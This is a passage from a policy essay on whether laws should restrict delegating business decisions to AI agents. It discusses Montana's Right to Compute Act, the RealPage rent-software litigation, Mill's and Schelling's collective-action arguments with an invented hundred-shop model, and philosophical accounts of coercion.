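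Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, agreed in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that software could lawfully control an LLC, and thought it could control most other kinds of company too. But he objected that such companies would be dangerous. He expected them to be most successful in crime, because a company with no human controller has nobody to imprison. It could also hide what it was, since American states generally don't know who controls the companies they register. A state that banned these companies would achieve little, because a company can move its registration elsewhere, and governments compete for the fees.

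LoPucki's forecast about crime was speculative, and a program committing fraud could probably find a human front man. But his objection concerns harm to third parties, so it isn't paternalistic. Bayern's company also has a weakness as an example of liberty, because once its founder has left, a law that dissolved it or put a person in charge wouldn't restrict anyone's choices about their own affairs. She gave the property away, and no owner has taken her place. She can complain that the state is frustrating a plan she once made, but the law has long limited how far people can bind the future through similar plans, such as trusts that tie up their money after death.

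### Montana's right to compute

Montana has written a version of the liberty objection into law. The governor signed the state's Right to Compute Act on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). Under the act, government limits on citizens' ability to own or privately use computing resources for lawful purposes count as restrictions on their rights to property and free expression. Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) requires any such limit to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

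That wording comes from constitutional law, where courts test a restriction more or less strictly according to what it restricts.

| What a law restricts | What the government must show |
|---|---|
| Ordinary business conduct, including contracts | A conceivable legitimate reason |
| Commercial speech, such as advertising | A substantial interest and a reasonable fit between the law and that interest |
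| Most other speech, because of its content | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law |

Since 1937, a rule about how a shop sets its prices has normally faced rational-basis review. Montana's act applies something like strict scrutiny whenever the rule restricts the use of a computer. Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order" in protecting the public that the state can't achieve by less restrictive means. BillTrack50 lists public safety, fraud prevention and the protection of minors from harmful synthetic content among the interests that could qualify. Preserving human decision-making for people who value it would be much harder to justify as a compelling interest.

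The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) finds that the state constitution's protections for property and expression together imply a right to own and use technological tools. The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*, which supports such laws, describes the right as belonging to organisations as well as individuals. But these two liberties fit people better than companies. A firm's claim to the right rests mainly on property, and owning a computer has never included a right to do everything one can do with it.

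It is also unclear how far the act protects delegation. Its definition of an AI system covers systems that produce decisions, so letting one decide is arguably a use of computing resources. But the right covers only lawful purposes. An employer could argue that dismissing a worker is a lawful purpose and that a mandate restricts only the means. The state could reply that it had made unreviewed dismissals unlawful. Because the act is an ordinary statute, it can restrain cities and state agencies, but a later legislature could override it by passing a mandate.

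The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for conservative state legislators, has published a version of the law for other states to adopt. A 2025 proposal in New Hampshire called for a right to compute in the state constitution, which would be much harder for a later majority to override than an ordinary law.

### RealPage and free speech

RealPage, which sells landlords software that recommends rents, has been more successful than most firms at turning a complaint about regulation into a claim about liberty. New York passed a law against such software in October 2025, and Multifamily Dive describes it as the first statewide ban. The law applies to software that performs a "coordinating function", meaning that it collects rents or similar data from two or more landlords, analyses the data by computer and recommends rents or other lease terms. One subsection forbids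 landlords to knowingly or recklessly set rents on such a recommendation. Another forbids anyone to help landlords agree not to compete, including by supplying the software. A company can face a fine of up to $1 million, and an individual up to four years in prison.

RealPage sued before the law took effect. RealPage's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) argues that a recommended rent is advice, which the First Amendment protects even when a computer produces it. The law would stop a landlord from using an AI chatbot to work out what rent to ask, but a tenant could still use one to work out what to offer. One of the law's sponsors had conceded that the law might apply to a small landlord who asked ChatGPT to analyse rents on the internet. RealPage added that its current software uses no competitor's private data to recommend a rent, and that the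 state could already use antitrust laws against real collusion.

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, answered that the law regulates conduct. MLex's *New York AG files reply supporting dismissal of RealPage's challenge* (2026) summarises her argument that the software creates a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement, in which competitors coordinate through a shared supplier without speaking to one another. On that account, landlords use the software's recommendations to fix prices, so the recommendations deserve no more protection than a letter setting up a cartel.

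On 29 September 2026 Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked the state from enforcing the subsection on landlords. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test For Personalized* (2026) reports that she treated the software's rent recommendations as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. She called the decision a "close call", and Eslinger's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* (2026) reports that she found RealPage only "marginally" likely to win. Her concern was the law's breadth. As she read it, a landlord would break it by following the advice of a consultant who had gathered public rents, run them through software and suggested a figure.

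The injunction is narrow. Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York’s Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026) notes that it leaves the subsection on suppliers in force and doesn't stop private lawsuits. James asked the judge on 14 October to reconsider. Two weeks later, Monterose's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* (2026) reported that RealPage had urged the judge to stand by the ruling.

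RealPage relies heavily on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down Vermont's limits on selling doctors' prescribing records for use in marketing. Justice Breyer warned in dissent that the Court risked reviving *Lochner* by treating ordinary business regulation as a restriction on speech. His worry applies here too, because almost every business decision now involves data and a recommendation. If restricting the recommendation always counts as restricting speech, firms can use the First Amendment to recover much of the protection from regulation that they lost in 1937. Judge Caproni's middle test limits that danger, because New York could probably meet it with a more precise law.

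The case gives firms that want to delegate less support than it seems to, because RealPage defends its software as advice. It insists in its brief that landlords keep "complete discretion" over rents and often depart from the recommendation. New York's law applied to landlords even when they approved every rent themselves. A human-involvement mandate, by contrast, would let RealPage recommend any rent and would require only that a landlord make the decision. Such a mandate restricts what the landlord does, so it is much easier to defend as regulation of conduct.

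Landlords who did delegate may be worse off. *RealPage And Most Landlords Must Face NJ's Antitrust Claims* (Koenig, 2026) reports that a federal judge allowed New Jersey's main antitrust claims against RealPage and a group of landlords to proceed. The state alleged that all but one of the landlords had largely ceded their pricing decisions to RealPage. It still has to prove this, but the case shows how a firm can lose legal protection by handing over a decision.

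Free-speech law may work in the same way. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) was a Supreme Court case about social media companies' right to choose what they publish. The Illusion of More's *Are AI Outputs Protected Speech?* quotes Justice Amy Coney Barrett's example of platform owners who "hand the reins" to an AI tool and ask it to remove hateful material. She doubted whether a person would then have made an expressive choice. The Nation (2024) saw more openness to regulating technology in her opinion than in the majority opinion.

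Edward Davila, a federal judge in California, took a similar view in August 2026 when he refused to block a law that companies had challenged as a restriction on their personalised feeds. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) describes the ruling, and Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* quotes his finding that relying on algorithms' "number-crunching capabilities is not an expressive judgment". Techdirt thinks he was wrong, because a company expresses a view when it decides what its algorithm should favour. That criticism is reasonable for a feed with detailed editorial rules, but it would be of little help to a landlord who had simply told his agent to maximise income.

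Legislators can also avoid much of the problem by writing narrower laws. New Jersey's FAIR Act, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, concentrates on competitors' non-public data and parallel pricing. According to Lowenstein Sandler, this may make it harder to challenge than New York's law. The FAIR Act also exempts spreadsheets that don't use AI and need a person to analyse them. Another New York law requires companies to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. Clark Hill's *NY Algorithmic Pricing Act Withstands First Amendment Challenge* (2025) reports that this law survived a free-speech challenge in October 2025. A retailers' trade group, the NRF, has appealed (NRF 2026). The supermarket could comply with a disclosure law like this and still let its agents set every price.

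## Can a ban serve people who would delegate only because their rivals do?

A shop owner who likes setting his own prices may still let an AI agent set them because a competitor with an agent is taking his customers. He might then support a ban on such agents. According to the liberty objection, a ban overrides people's judgement of their own interests, but this owner thinks he would be better off if neither he nor his competitor delegated, and he can't bring that about alone.

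### Mill's nine-hour day

In *The Principles of Political Economy*, Mill describes a case of this kind, in which factory workers would earn as much, or nearly as much, for nine hours' work as for ten, and most of them know it. Without a law, Mill argues, each worker would still have reason to work the tenth hour, because he would lose either his job or a tenth of his wages if he refused while others worked it.

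A general agreement to stop at nine hours would be fragile, because breaking it pays better the more people keep it. When nearly everyone stops at nine hours, a worker who continues for a tenth gets ten hours' wages for the first nine and another hour's pay for the tenth. Mill thought that only a law, or public opinion as strict as a law, could sustain the agreement. The law's purpose would be "to give effect to" the workers' judgement of their own interest, not to overrule it, by guaranteeing each of them that his competitors will stop at nine hours too.

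Mill saw no harm in letting some people work ten hours if a large majority worked nine, since the workers as a class would keep most of the benefit and those who preferred money to leisure could have it. He thought it would be best if nine hours became the custom and anyone was free to work longer. But he doubted that the custom would last, because so many would want the extra pay that others would have to join them. Everyone would then work ten hours for the old wage, so even those who had chosen the longer day for the money would earn nothing extra.

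His case for compulsion therefore depends on a prediction about how many people would keep working ten hours if others worked fewer. It doesn't depend on their being foolish or wronging anybody. It also depends on the factories keeping their markets under the shorter day, which he called a question of fact. He did not recommend the law. Earlier in the same chapter, he put the burden of proof on whoever defends a prohibition, even where the conduct affects other people.

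### Hockey helmets

The same problem arises in sport. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, begins with Teddy Green, a Boston hockey player who had suffered a brain injury from a stick. *Newsweek* had asked why players still went without helmets. Some were vain, some feared ridicule, and many thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One player admitted that going without a helmet was foolish, but said he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't". He thought everyone would wear one, and nobody would mind, if the league required it. The Taipei Times (2005) reports that players who went without helmets when free to choose almost always favoured a helmet rule in secret ballots.

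The economist Schelling generalised the case. Each of many people has two options. The first is better for him whatever the others do, but everybody does better as more people choose the second. If enough people choose the second, they end up better off than if nobody had, even though the free riders who choose the first do better still. Schelling called the smallest number of people needed for this *k*.

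He also noticed that a rule can change what a choice means. A player who chooses to wear a helmet may look timid, but nobody thinks that of a baseball batter, who has to wear one. Similarly, a bank may think an owner is old-fashioned for approving every price himself until the law makes all his competitors do it too. A rule could also hurt an owner who is proud of running his shop personally, since he has less to be proud of once everyone must do it.

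### A trade with a hundred shops

In an invented model, a trade consists of 100 owner-run shops, and a share *x* of the owners delegate pricing and purchasing to AI agents. An owner who delegates earns 130 − 30*x* a year, and one who doesn't earns 100 − 40*x*. Both figures fall as delegation spreads, because delegators take customers from one another as well as from the other owners. An owner always earns 30 + 10*x* more by delegating.

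Seventy of the owners value deciding for themselves at 20 a year. The other thirty find it a burden and would pay 10 to be rid of it. Even if nobody else has delegated, one of the seventy can earn 30 more by delegating and loses only the 20 he places on deciding for himself, so he delegates. The thirty have even more reason to delegate, so all hundred owners end up doing it, and each gets 100.

| | All delegate | Ban on delegating | Seventy decide, thirty delegate |
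|---|---|---|---|
| Each owner who values deciding | 100 | 120 | 108 |
| Each owner who finds it a burden | 100 | 90 | 121 |
| All hundred owners | 10,000 | 11,100 | 11,190 |

Under a ban, every owner still earns 100, but the seventy also get to decide for themselves, which makes them 20 better off. The thirty are 10 worse off, so the owners' total rises by 1,100.

The rise in the total doesn't show that the ban is fair. If only 34 owners had valued deciding, the ban would still have raised the total by 20 while making the other 66 worse off. Mill's argument requires more than a higher total, because it depends on what the people under the law want.

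The last column shows the arrangement Mill would have preferred, in which most owners keep to the custom and the rest are free to depart from it. Everyone does better than when all delegate, and the total is higher than under the ban. Schelling pointed out that this can happen, and that a rule binding everyone may then be too strict. But the arrangement won't last by itself. Any of the seventy who keep to the custom could earn 33 more by delegating and would give up only 20, so sooner or later one will delegate, and others will follow.

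### Would an agreement be enough?

A supporter of freedom of contract can ask why the seventy don't bind one another by contract and leave the thirty alone. In the model, they could. If the seventy keep deciding for themselves while the thirty delegate, each of the seventy gets 108, compared with 100 when everyone delegates. A group of fifty would only break even, and larger groups do better. A fine of 15 a year for leaving the contract would be enough to keep the seventy in it.

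Getting them to sign is harder, because each would like the others to sign while he stays out. They could agree that nobody is bound until all seventy have signed, but then a single owner could block the scheme. A pact among rivals about how they set prices may also count as a cartel under competition law, so they might need the legislature's permission. Even so, a law that enforces an agreement among willing owners restricts liberty much less than one that binds unwilling owners.

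The agreement works only because delegation by the thirty does moderate damage to the seventy. Suppose owners who decide for themselves earn 100 − 80*x*, so that each rival's delegation reduces their earnings by twice as much. The seventy would then get 96 each while the thirty delegated, which is less than the 100 they get by delegating too. No contract among themselves could help them, so they would need a law that also bound the thirty. The same happens with the original figures if only forty owners value deciding, since sixty delegating rivals would also push them down to 96. The sixty who don't want the law would then outnumber the forty who need it.

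The argument for a ban depends on the size of the competitive penalty for not delegating. Owners who value deciding can keep doing so without a ban if the penalty is small, but they may need a ban that binds everyone if it is large.

### Owners who would wait for their rivals

In the model so far, the seventy would delegate even if none of their competitors did, because delegating first leaves them better off. Other owners might delegate only because their rivals do. Suppose the seventy value deciding at 35 instead of 20. Delegating is then worth 10*x* − 5 to each of them, so they gain from it only after more than half the shops have delegated. If just the thirty delegate, the seventy keep deciding for themselves and get 123 each. If delegation somehow spreads past half, each remaining owner is better off delegating too, and everyone ends up with 100.

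These owners need reassurance more than a permanent ban. Schelling distinguishes better outcomes that sustain themselves once people reach them from those that someone has to enforce. In the first case, Mill's hope for a custom that people keep voluntarily is realistic. A trade association's pledge might stop delegation from spreading, and a temporary rule could bring it back below half and then lapse.

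A legislature cannot easily tell which kind of owner it is dealing with, because both kinds will say that they delegate only because their rivals do. The hockey player gave the same reason for not wearing a helmet, although he may also have wanted the advantage of going without one. A survey could ask owners whether they would start delegating if none of their competitors had. Those who said yes would need enforcement, but a promise might be enough for the others.

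### Evidence of a trap

Some people buy things they would pay to abolish. In an experiment reported in *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Some of the offers were real, so careless answers could cost students money. The researchers then asked what it would be worth to the students to have every participating student on campus leave as well. The averages for current users were as follows.

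| What four weeks' access is worth | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The others keep using it | $55 | $47 |
| The others are also asked to leave, and some do | $39 | $37 |
| All participants on campus would leave together | −$24 | −$6 |

The negative figures mean that the average user would pay to have the platform switched off for everyone, including himself. Among users, 60% put a negative value on TikTok and 46% on Instagram. The most common reason such people gave for staying was fear of missing out. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), a journal article by the same economists, explains that ordinary measures produce the $55 figure instead of the −$24 because they hold everyone else's use fixed.

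The students' answers were not entirely consistent, since 60% of TikTok users had put a negative value on it but only 33% said, when asked directly, that they would prefer a world without it. Students also have more reason than most people to fear missing out, and missing friends' news is different from losing customers. The experiment can't show that shop owners are in a trap, but it does show that the number who delegate is poor evidence that they are glad delegation exists. A similar experiment could measure directly whether they are glad, by asking each owner what he would pay to keep his own agent and then what he would pay for the whole trade to keep or lose theirs.

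Bursztyn and colleagues don't recommend a ban for adults, because many users benefit from the platforms. They prefer to restrict features that make staying away needlessly worse, such as hiding comments from people without an account, and they favour voluntary schemes in which groups cut back together. A similar rule for the shops might stop a supplier from giving its best terms only to buyers who order through an AI agent. That would reduce the competitive penalty for not using one, without taking away anyone's agent.

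*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes a different trap, in which firms lose money as well as a way of working. In its model, competing firms replace workers with AI. Workers are also customers, so each layoff reduces sales for the whole sector, but the firm that lays off the worker bears only its own share of the loss. With 100 equal firms, that share is 1%.

In one of the paper's numerical examples, AI does a task for 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income on the sector's products, and laid-off workers recover 30% of their lost income. Automating a task therefore saves a firm 70% of a wage and costs the sector 35% of a wage in sales (half of the 70% that the worker doesn't recover). Each further task is harder to automate than the last. If the firms acted together, they would stop when this difficulty added 35% of a wage to the cost of automating the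 next task. With very many competitors, each firm ignores the lost sales and continues until the difficulty adds 70%, so they automate twice as much as would maximise their joint profits. Each firm does this whatever the others do, so no voluntary agreement to automate less would be self-enforcing.

This result is theoretical, and it concerns workers' tasks, not decisions that an owner enjoys making. If displaced workers find better-paid jobs, the result reverses and firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax on each automated task, equal to the sales that the firm's rivals lose because of the automation. In their example, the best amount of automation is half the competitive amount, so a ban would reduce automation too much.

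### Owners who don't want the race to stop

In *Can Goodness Compete?*, a talk from July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two problems that people often confuse, and his distinction helps describe the disagreement between the seventy and the thirty. The first is an arms race in which both sides would rather keep smaller arsenals and spend the savings on something else. Nobody wants the race for its own sake, so the remedy is to coordinate, and Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about that. The second arises when one competitor wants the contest to continue. His example is "locusts", imaginary agents that care only about consuming resources as fast as possible. Nobody can negotiate a slower pace with them, so the only remedy is to prevent or restrain them.

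For the seventy, delegation is like an arms race, and a ban gives them the outcome they would have agreed on. The thirty get 100 when everyone delegates and 90 under the ban, so the ban cannot give effect to their judgement. Mill's argument therefore gives them no reason to accept it. Nor are the thirty like locusts, since they only want to stop setting prices. The ban's defenders still have to explain why the thirty should bear a burden for the benefit of the seventy.

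One answer is to compensate the thirty owners who lose from the ban. They lose 300 in total, while the other seventy gain 1,400. A levy of 5 on each of the seventy would raise 350, enough to give each of the thirty almost 12 and leave every owner better off than when all delegate. But any owner could claim to hate deciding in order to collect the money. Charging for exemptions would test such claims better, because only owners who really wanted to delegate would pay.

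An owner who wants to take over the whole trade is harder to satisfy. In the model every owner ends up with 100, but a real owner who delegates early may hope to move into his rivals' premises when they close, and could lose more from a ban than the seventy would pay. He is closer to Carlsmith's locusts, because he wants to win the contest. This kind of ambition is ordinary in business, though, and often good for customers. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require a good deal of restraint on competition, but he also finds such restraint frightening. The dangers he lists include stagnation and "the vices of guilds and monopolies".

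### Do delegators wrong their rivals?

Even if all hundred owners were trapped, libertarians could still reply that losing customers to a rival is not an injury. The seventy may dislike the result, but disliking it gives them no claim against the thirty.

Mill agreed, and he still made the argument about working hours. The two positions are consistent, because he never said that the ten-hour worker wrongs the nine-hour worker. The law would exist to let people do together what each of them wants and none can do alone. Mill thought penal laws exist chiefly for this reason. Everyone is better off if nobody steals, but nobody gains by being the only one who doesn't. If it were enough to say that each person is the best judge of his own interest, he argued, governments would have no business punishing theft.

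The comparison with theft favours the ban too much, because a thief takes what belongs to somebody, and we can justify the law to him without asking how many people voted for it. Limits on whaling, one of Schelling's examples, are a closer match. A whaler who ignores them takes whales that nobody owns, but all the whalers may lose if enough do the same. Few people think it unjust to bind a whaler who never agreed to the limits. This comparison still favours the ban a little too much, because whales can die out, while customers only move to another shop.

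In *On Liberty*, Mill thought the law might guarantee workers a weekly day of rest by suspending "the greater operations of industry", because each could take the day off only if the others did. He denied that this justified restricting how people spend their leisure, where one person's choice doesn't prevent another's. By the same reasoning, a law might restrict AI agents in a trade where one owner's delegation forces others to delegate too, but it should not stop a saver from letting an agent manage their pension.

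The libertarian reply therefore succeeds against the claim that delegators owe their rivals something, but it doesn't show that a legislature may never coordinate people who want to be coordinated. It also strengthens the complaint of the thirty, who would lose something under a ban even though they have wronged nobody. In the model they lose 10 each, a modest burden like those that ordinary business rules impose. A law that ruined them would need a much better reason than their competitors' preferences.

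### What customers lose

A ban also affects the shops' customers. A ban that raises the hundred owners' total by 1,100 is a net loss if customers would have gained more than 1,100 from delegation. Suppose one unit in the model is $1,000 and the shops have 100,000 customers between them. The ban then does more harm than good if delegation would save the average customer more than $11 a year.

The model doesn't specify how much customers gain, but we can estimate it from the source of the delegators' advantage. The first owner to delegate earns 30 more than before, but that gain disappears once everyone has delegated. If the 30 was a real saving in costs, competition has passed it on in lower prices. Customers then gain about 3,000 in total, and a ban would leave owners and customers together 1,900 worse off. If the 30 came from drawing customers away from rivals, for example because the owner's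 agent was better at buying the top place in search results, customers may gain almost nothing once every shop has such an agent.

Hockey helmets are like the search results example, because a player who skates without one gains only at his opponents' expense, and spectators see much the same game either way. Mill's factory is closer to the cost-saving example, because the tenth hour of work produces more cloth. Delegated pricing and purchasing probably take some customers from rivals and also save some costs. The case for a ban is strongest in trades where agents mostly compete for the same customers, and defenders of a ban would have to show that this is true of the trade they want to regulate.

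They might answer that $11 means little to a customer, while running his own shop means a great deal to an owner. But the model already includes what it means to him, as the 20 he would give up for it. Willingness to pay does understate how much something matters to a person with little money, but some of the customers are poor too. A better answer is that societies accept higher prices for many good purposes, including shorter working hours. This shows that customers' savings don't always come first, but not that 70 owners' enjoyment of pricing outweighs them.

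If a defender refused to weigh gains against losses, and said that people should be able to keep running their own shops whatever the losses, the thirty could use the same argument to say that they should be able to delegate, however much the seventy lose.

### Who writes the mandate?

A ban also deserves distrust for a practical reason, which is that the people who push hardest for it may want protection from competition. A shop owner who can't afford good software has as much reason to support it as one who loves setting prices herself. Schelling warned that people who solve a collective action problem may do so at everyone else's expense, like conspirators who organise a monopoly.

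Mill's other example of the same principle is open to this suspicion. Edward Gibbon Wakefield had proposed that colonies charge a high price for unoccupied land, so that settlers would work for wages for some years before buying farms. Mill thought this served every settler, since a farm is worth more when there are labourers to hire, and he dismissed critics who said that each settler could judge his own interest. But keeping up the supply of hired labour also suited those who already owned farms very well. The scheme was milder than a ban, because a settler who wanted land badly enough could still pay for it.

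Critics of mandates have a recent example in New York's Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government Act, or LOADinG Act. According to Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended*, the original act provided for meaningful human review of certain automated decisions, impact assessments, and protection for public employees. *New York's LOADinG Act*, published by the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank that opposes the law, traces what happened to these provisions. It reports that the bill had no employment provisions when introduced in June 2023, and that its sponsor added them in June 2024, three days before it passed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. Over the next 14 months, legislators repeatedly enacted rules on oversight and then repealed or narrowed them, while the job protections spread from state agencies to schools, public universities, counties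 and towns.

Hochul signed the latest amendment on 13 February 2026, according to BillTrack50. The text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), forbids public employers from using AI in a way that causes employees to lose their positions or reduces their ordinary hours, wages or benefits. It also forbids transferring employees' existing duties to an AI system. This is far stricter than a human-involvement mandate because it protects existing work whether or not that work involves decisions. If clerks now sort permit applications, an agency might break the law by letting AI sort them, even if an official approved every application.

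The public employees' unions were open about what they had gained. CSEA's flyer *Legislative Victory* (2026) tells members that the law protects them from displacement by AI. Empire Center's *Unions Reprogram NYS to Do Less with More*, also critical of the act, calls the original version "a play by the unions". The teachers' union, NYSUT (2025), also gave a public-interest reason, arguing in a memo to legislators that "actual human decision making must take precedent over automation" where public employees make decisions that could change people's lives. That is a good argument for human review, but it doesn't support a rule about who sorts the forms.

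The critics overstate parts of their case. The Manhattan Institute claims that the act prevents almost any productivity improvement through AI, but its productivity evidence comes largely from AI assistants that helped staff write and search faster, and it isn't clear that such assistants take over anybody's duties. It also says the accountability requirements are gone, although the 2026 text still requires public employers to publish, where feasible, a list of the automated tools they use in employment decisions. And Mill's argument was never the reason for this law, since a benefits office doesn't lose customers to a rival.

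Still, the history supports the critics' main worry. A bill about how the government makes decisions became mainly a law about who keeps which work, and the group with the most at stake gained the most from the revisions. The same could easily happen to a ban that shopkeepers had asked for.

Legislators can reduce the danger by limiting the ban to particular decisions and leaving the surrounding tasks free. They can also examine what the ban's supporters would gain. In the model, a ban leaves every owner's earnings at 100, so the seventy gain only the chance to decide. If a ban would raise a real trade's profits, its members have another reason to ask for one, and their claim to value human judgement deserves less trust. An expiry date also helps, because it requires supporters to make their case again with evidence. New York's extended job protections lapse on 1 July 2028 unless the legislature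 renews them.

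## Are people who delegate under competitive pressure coerced?

A supporter of a ban on delegation can argue that the shop owner doesn't delegate freely. If he will lose the shop unless he lets an agent set his prices, he hands over the decision much as a man hands his wallet to a robber. The liberty objection protects only voluntary delegation, so on this view it doesn't cover him, and a ban takes away no freedom he really had.

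The two claims in this reply are that pressure makes his delegation involuntary and that forbidding what people do involuntarily does not reduce their freedom. Philosophers disagree about the first claim. The second is harder to defend, although it sounds more obvious.

The pressure can come from an employer, a trading partner or the market. An employer may tell a programmer to let an AI agent write and release code without her approval, or lose her job. A wholesaler may stop taking telephone orders and sell only to shops whose AI agents deal with its own. A shop owner may also delegate without anyone demanding it, because customers are leaving for a rival whose AI agent has cut prices.

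### Hale on property and pressure

All of this is coercion by the standard of the American lawyer and economist Robert Hale. His *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923) argues against the idea that people in a free market escape coercion as long as the government stays out of it. Property law forbids a penniless man to eat food that somebody else owns, and he can't grow his own without land. Hale concluded that property law therefore forces him to work for whoever will pay him. Someone who buys a bag of peanuts for five cents is under a trivial form of the same pressure, because she pays to lift a legal ban on eating them.

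The shop owner is somewhere between the two. His landlord can evict him if he stops paying rent, and he can pay it only if customers spend money that the law entitles them to keep. Hale held that customers coerce business owners by withholding their money, and that workers coerce them by threatening to leave.

A definition this wide gives little support to a ban. Hale warned that "to call an act coercive is not by any means to condemn it". The blog post *Are Markets Coercive?* observes that progressive legal scholars and post-liberal conservatives now use his argument to attack capitalism, but the argument applies equally to regulation. Hale thought moving control of a factory from its owner to officials or a union would transfer the constraint without reducing it. A ban on AI pricing would likewise relieve one owner of pressure from his customers and put another under pressure from the state.

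Hale's argument does weaken the liberty objection in one respect. The objection can't treat a market without a mandate as free of constraint, because the law already decides who may withhold what from whom. Hale suggested looking at what people are actually able to do. Traffic police, for example, restrict drivers but make it easier for the average person to get around. Whether a rule about AI agents would have a similar effect depends on the trade.

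### Worse off than what?

Nozick gave a narrower definition in his 1969 essay "Coercion", which ties coercion to threats. Kiener explains in *Coercion* that a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if she doesn't comply, while an offer is a proposal to make her better off. Telling them apart requires a baseline with which to compare the result. Nozick used both the normal course of events and the morally required one. Where they differed, he chose whichever the recipient of the proposal would prefer.

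One of Nozick's examples resembles the wholesaler's new policy. A drug dealer who has always charged an addict $20 announces that the addict must now perform an unpleasant task as well. Nozick calls this a threat because the addict would prefer the usual arrangement. A wholesaler who has taken telephone orders for years and now insists on an agent has also added an unwelcome condition. The programmer's employer has done the same if the programmer has always approved her own code.

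But Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, draws on Harry Frankfurt to show that this baseline counts too many proposals as coercive. A seller who raises his price also departs from the usual terms. If the buyer can get a better price elsewhere, the new one is unattractive but not coercive. Whether the wholesaler coerces the shop owner therefore depends largely on whether the shop owner can still buy from another wholesaler.

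Zimmerman's own theory allows some offers to be coercive. A wage offer coerces workers if they would strongly prefer another situation that is technically and economically feasible, and the employers prevent them from having it. By the same test, a wholesaler that bought every competitor with a telephone desk and then closed the desks would coerce shops that strongly preferred to order by telephone. The encyclopedia entry *Coercive Wage Offers* reports an objection by Lawrence Alexander. Employers could always give all their capital to their workers, so by keeping it they "prevent" a situation the workers would prefer, and almost every wage offer becomes coercive. One could also say that any shop owner who uses an agent prevents the trade from being free of agents.

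In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick argued that a worker who must choose between a bad job and starvation still works voluntarily if everyone whose choices left him in that position acted within their rights. By this standard, if an employer has the right to dismiss a programmer for any reason, she delegates voluntarily when she gives in to his order to use AI, though Nozick's earlier test suggests that he threatened her.

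Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) also requires a coercive proposal to be wrongful, and the victim to be justified in giving in to it. An employer coerces an employee when he says "sleep with me or I will fire you", but not when he tells her to do her job or be fired. An order to use AI is usually like the second demand, unless it breaks her contract or requires her to endanger someone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer accepted several baselines and thought the right one depends on what the coercion claim is about.

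Neither philosopher's account covers ordinary competition. E-International Relations' *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom?* explains that coercion on Nozick's account always involves a proposal, and the rival across the street hasn't made one. He would prefer that the owner keep setting prices by hand. The customers want cheaper groceries and don't care how the owner decides what to charge.

### No acceptable alternative

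The political philosopher G. A. Cohen rejected the appeal to rights. If people were forced only when others acted wrongly, he argued, a criminal serving a just sentence would not be forced to stay in prison. In "The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom", Cohen held that a person is forced to do something if he has no reasonable or acceptable alternative, even if nobody has threatened him.

This account fits the shop owner best, but it doesn't cover every owner who feels pressure. Suppose he would earn $50,000 a year with an agent and values deciding for himself at $8,000. If refusing cut his earnings to $40,000, he would be only $2,000 worse off overall, and refusing would be a reasonable choice. If it cut them to $5,000, he would be $37,000 worse off and couldn't live on that income. Zimmerman also requires a large gap between complying and refusing before he calls a proposal coercive, and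 he doubts that anyone can say exactly how large.

Whether owners are coerced also depends on what other work they could find. An owner who could become a supermarket buyer for $45,000 has an alternative that a sixty-year-old with eight years left on his lease may not have. In the model of a hundred shops, an owner who alone refused to delegate would earn about 60 instead of 100, which could ruin them or only force them to live on less.

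Cohen also noticed that people may be free individually but not as a group. He imagined ten people in a locked room with a key that will let only one of them out. Each is free to take it as long as the others don't, but they can't all leave. Shop owners could end up in a similar position. Some customers will pay extra for a shop where the owner chose everything himself, and any owner might open one. But if a hundred owners want to run such a shop and the city has only enough of these customers for three, 97 owners can't.

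The four accounts give these answers for the three kinds of pressure:

| Account | Employer's order | Supplier that deals only with agents | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hale | Coercion | Coercion | Coercion |
| Nozick | A threat in 1969; voluntary in 1974 if the employer acts within his rights | Much the same | Not coercion |
| Wertheimer | Coercion only if the order is wrongful | Coercion only if the refusal to deal is wrongful | Not coercion |
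| Cohen | Forced if no other acceptable job exists | Forced if no other acceptable supplier exists | Forced if refusing means losing an acceptable living |

Kiener finds that almost all theorists assume coercion comes from people and not from mere circumstances, and to that extent they side with Nozick and Wertheimer about competition. But *Coercive Wage Offers* describes Ann Cudd's alternative view that a social structure can coerce people even if nobody intends it to.

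### Does a ban take anything from someone who had no choice?

Even if Cohen is right and competition forces the owner to delegate, a ban can still reduce his freedom. Cohen held that people are free to do what they are forced to do, since force removes only their freedom to refuse. A ban would remove the freedom to comply as well. If the competitive pressure remained, the ban would not help the owner, just as a law against giving wallets to robbers would not help victims if the robbers kept their guns.

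A ban may still help the owner by binding his rivals too, but that is the collective-action argument again, and it doesn't depend on calling the pressure coercion. His lack of choice also doesn't justify binding owners who would delegate without pressure, like the thirty in the model who found deciding a burden.

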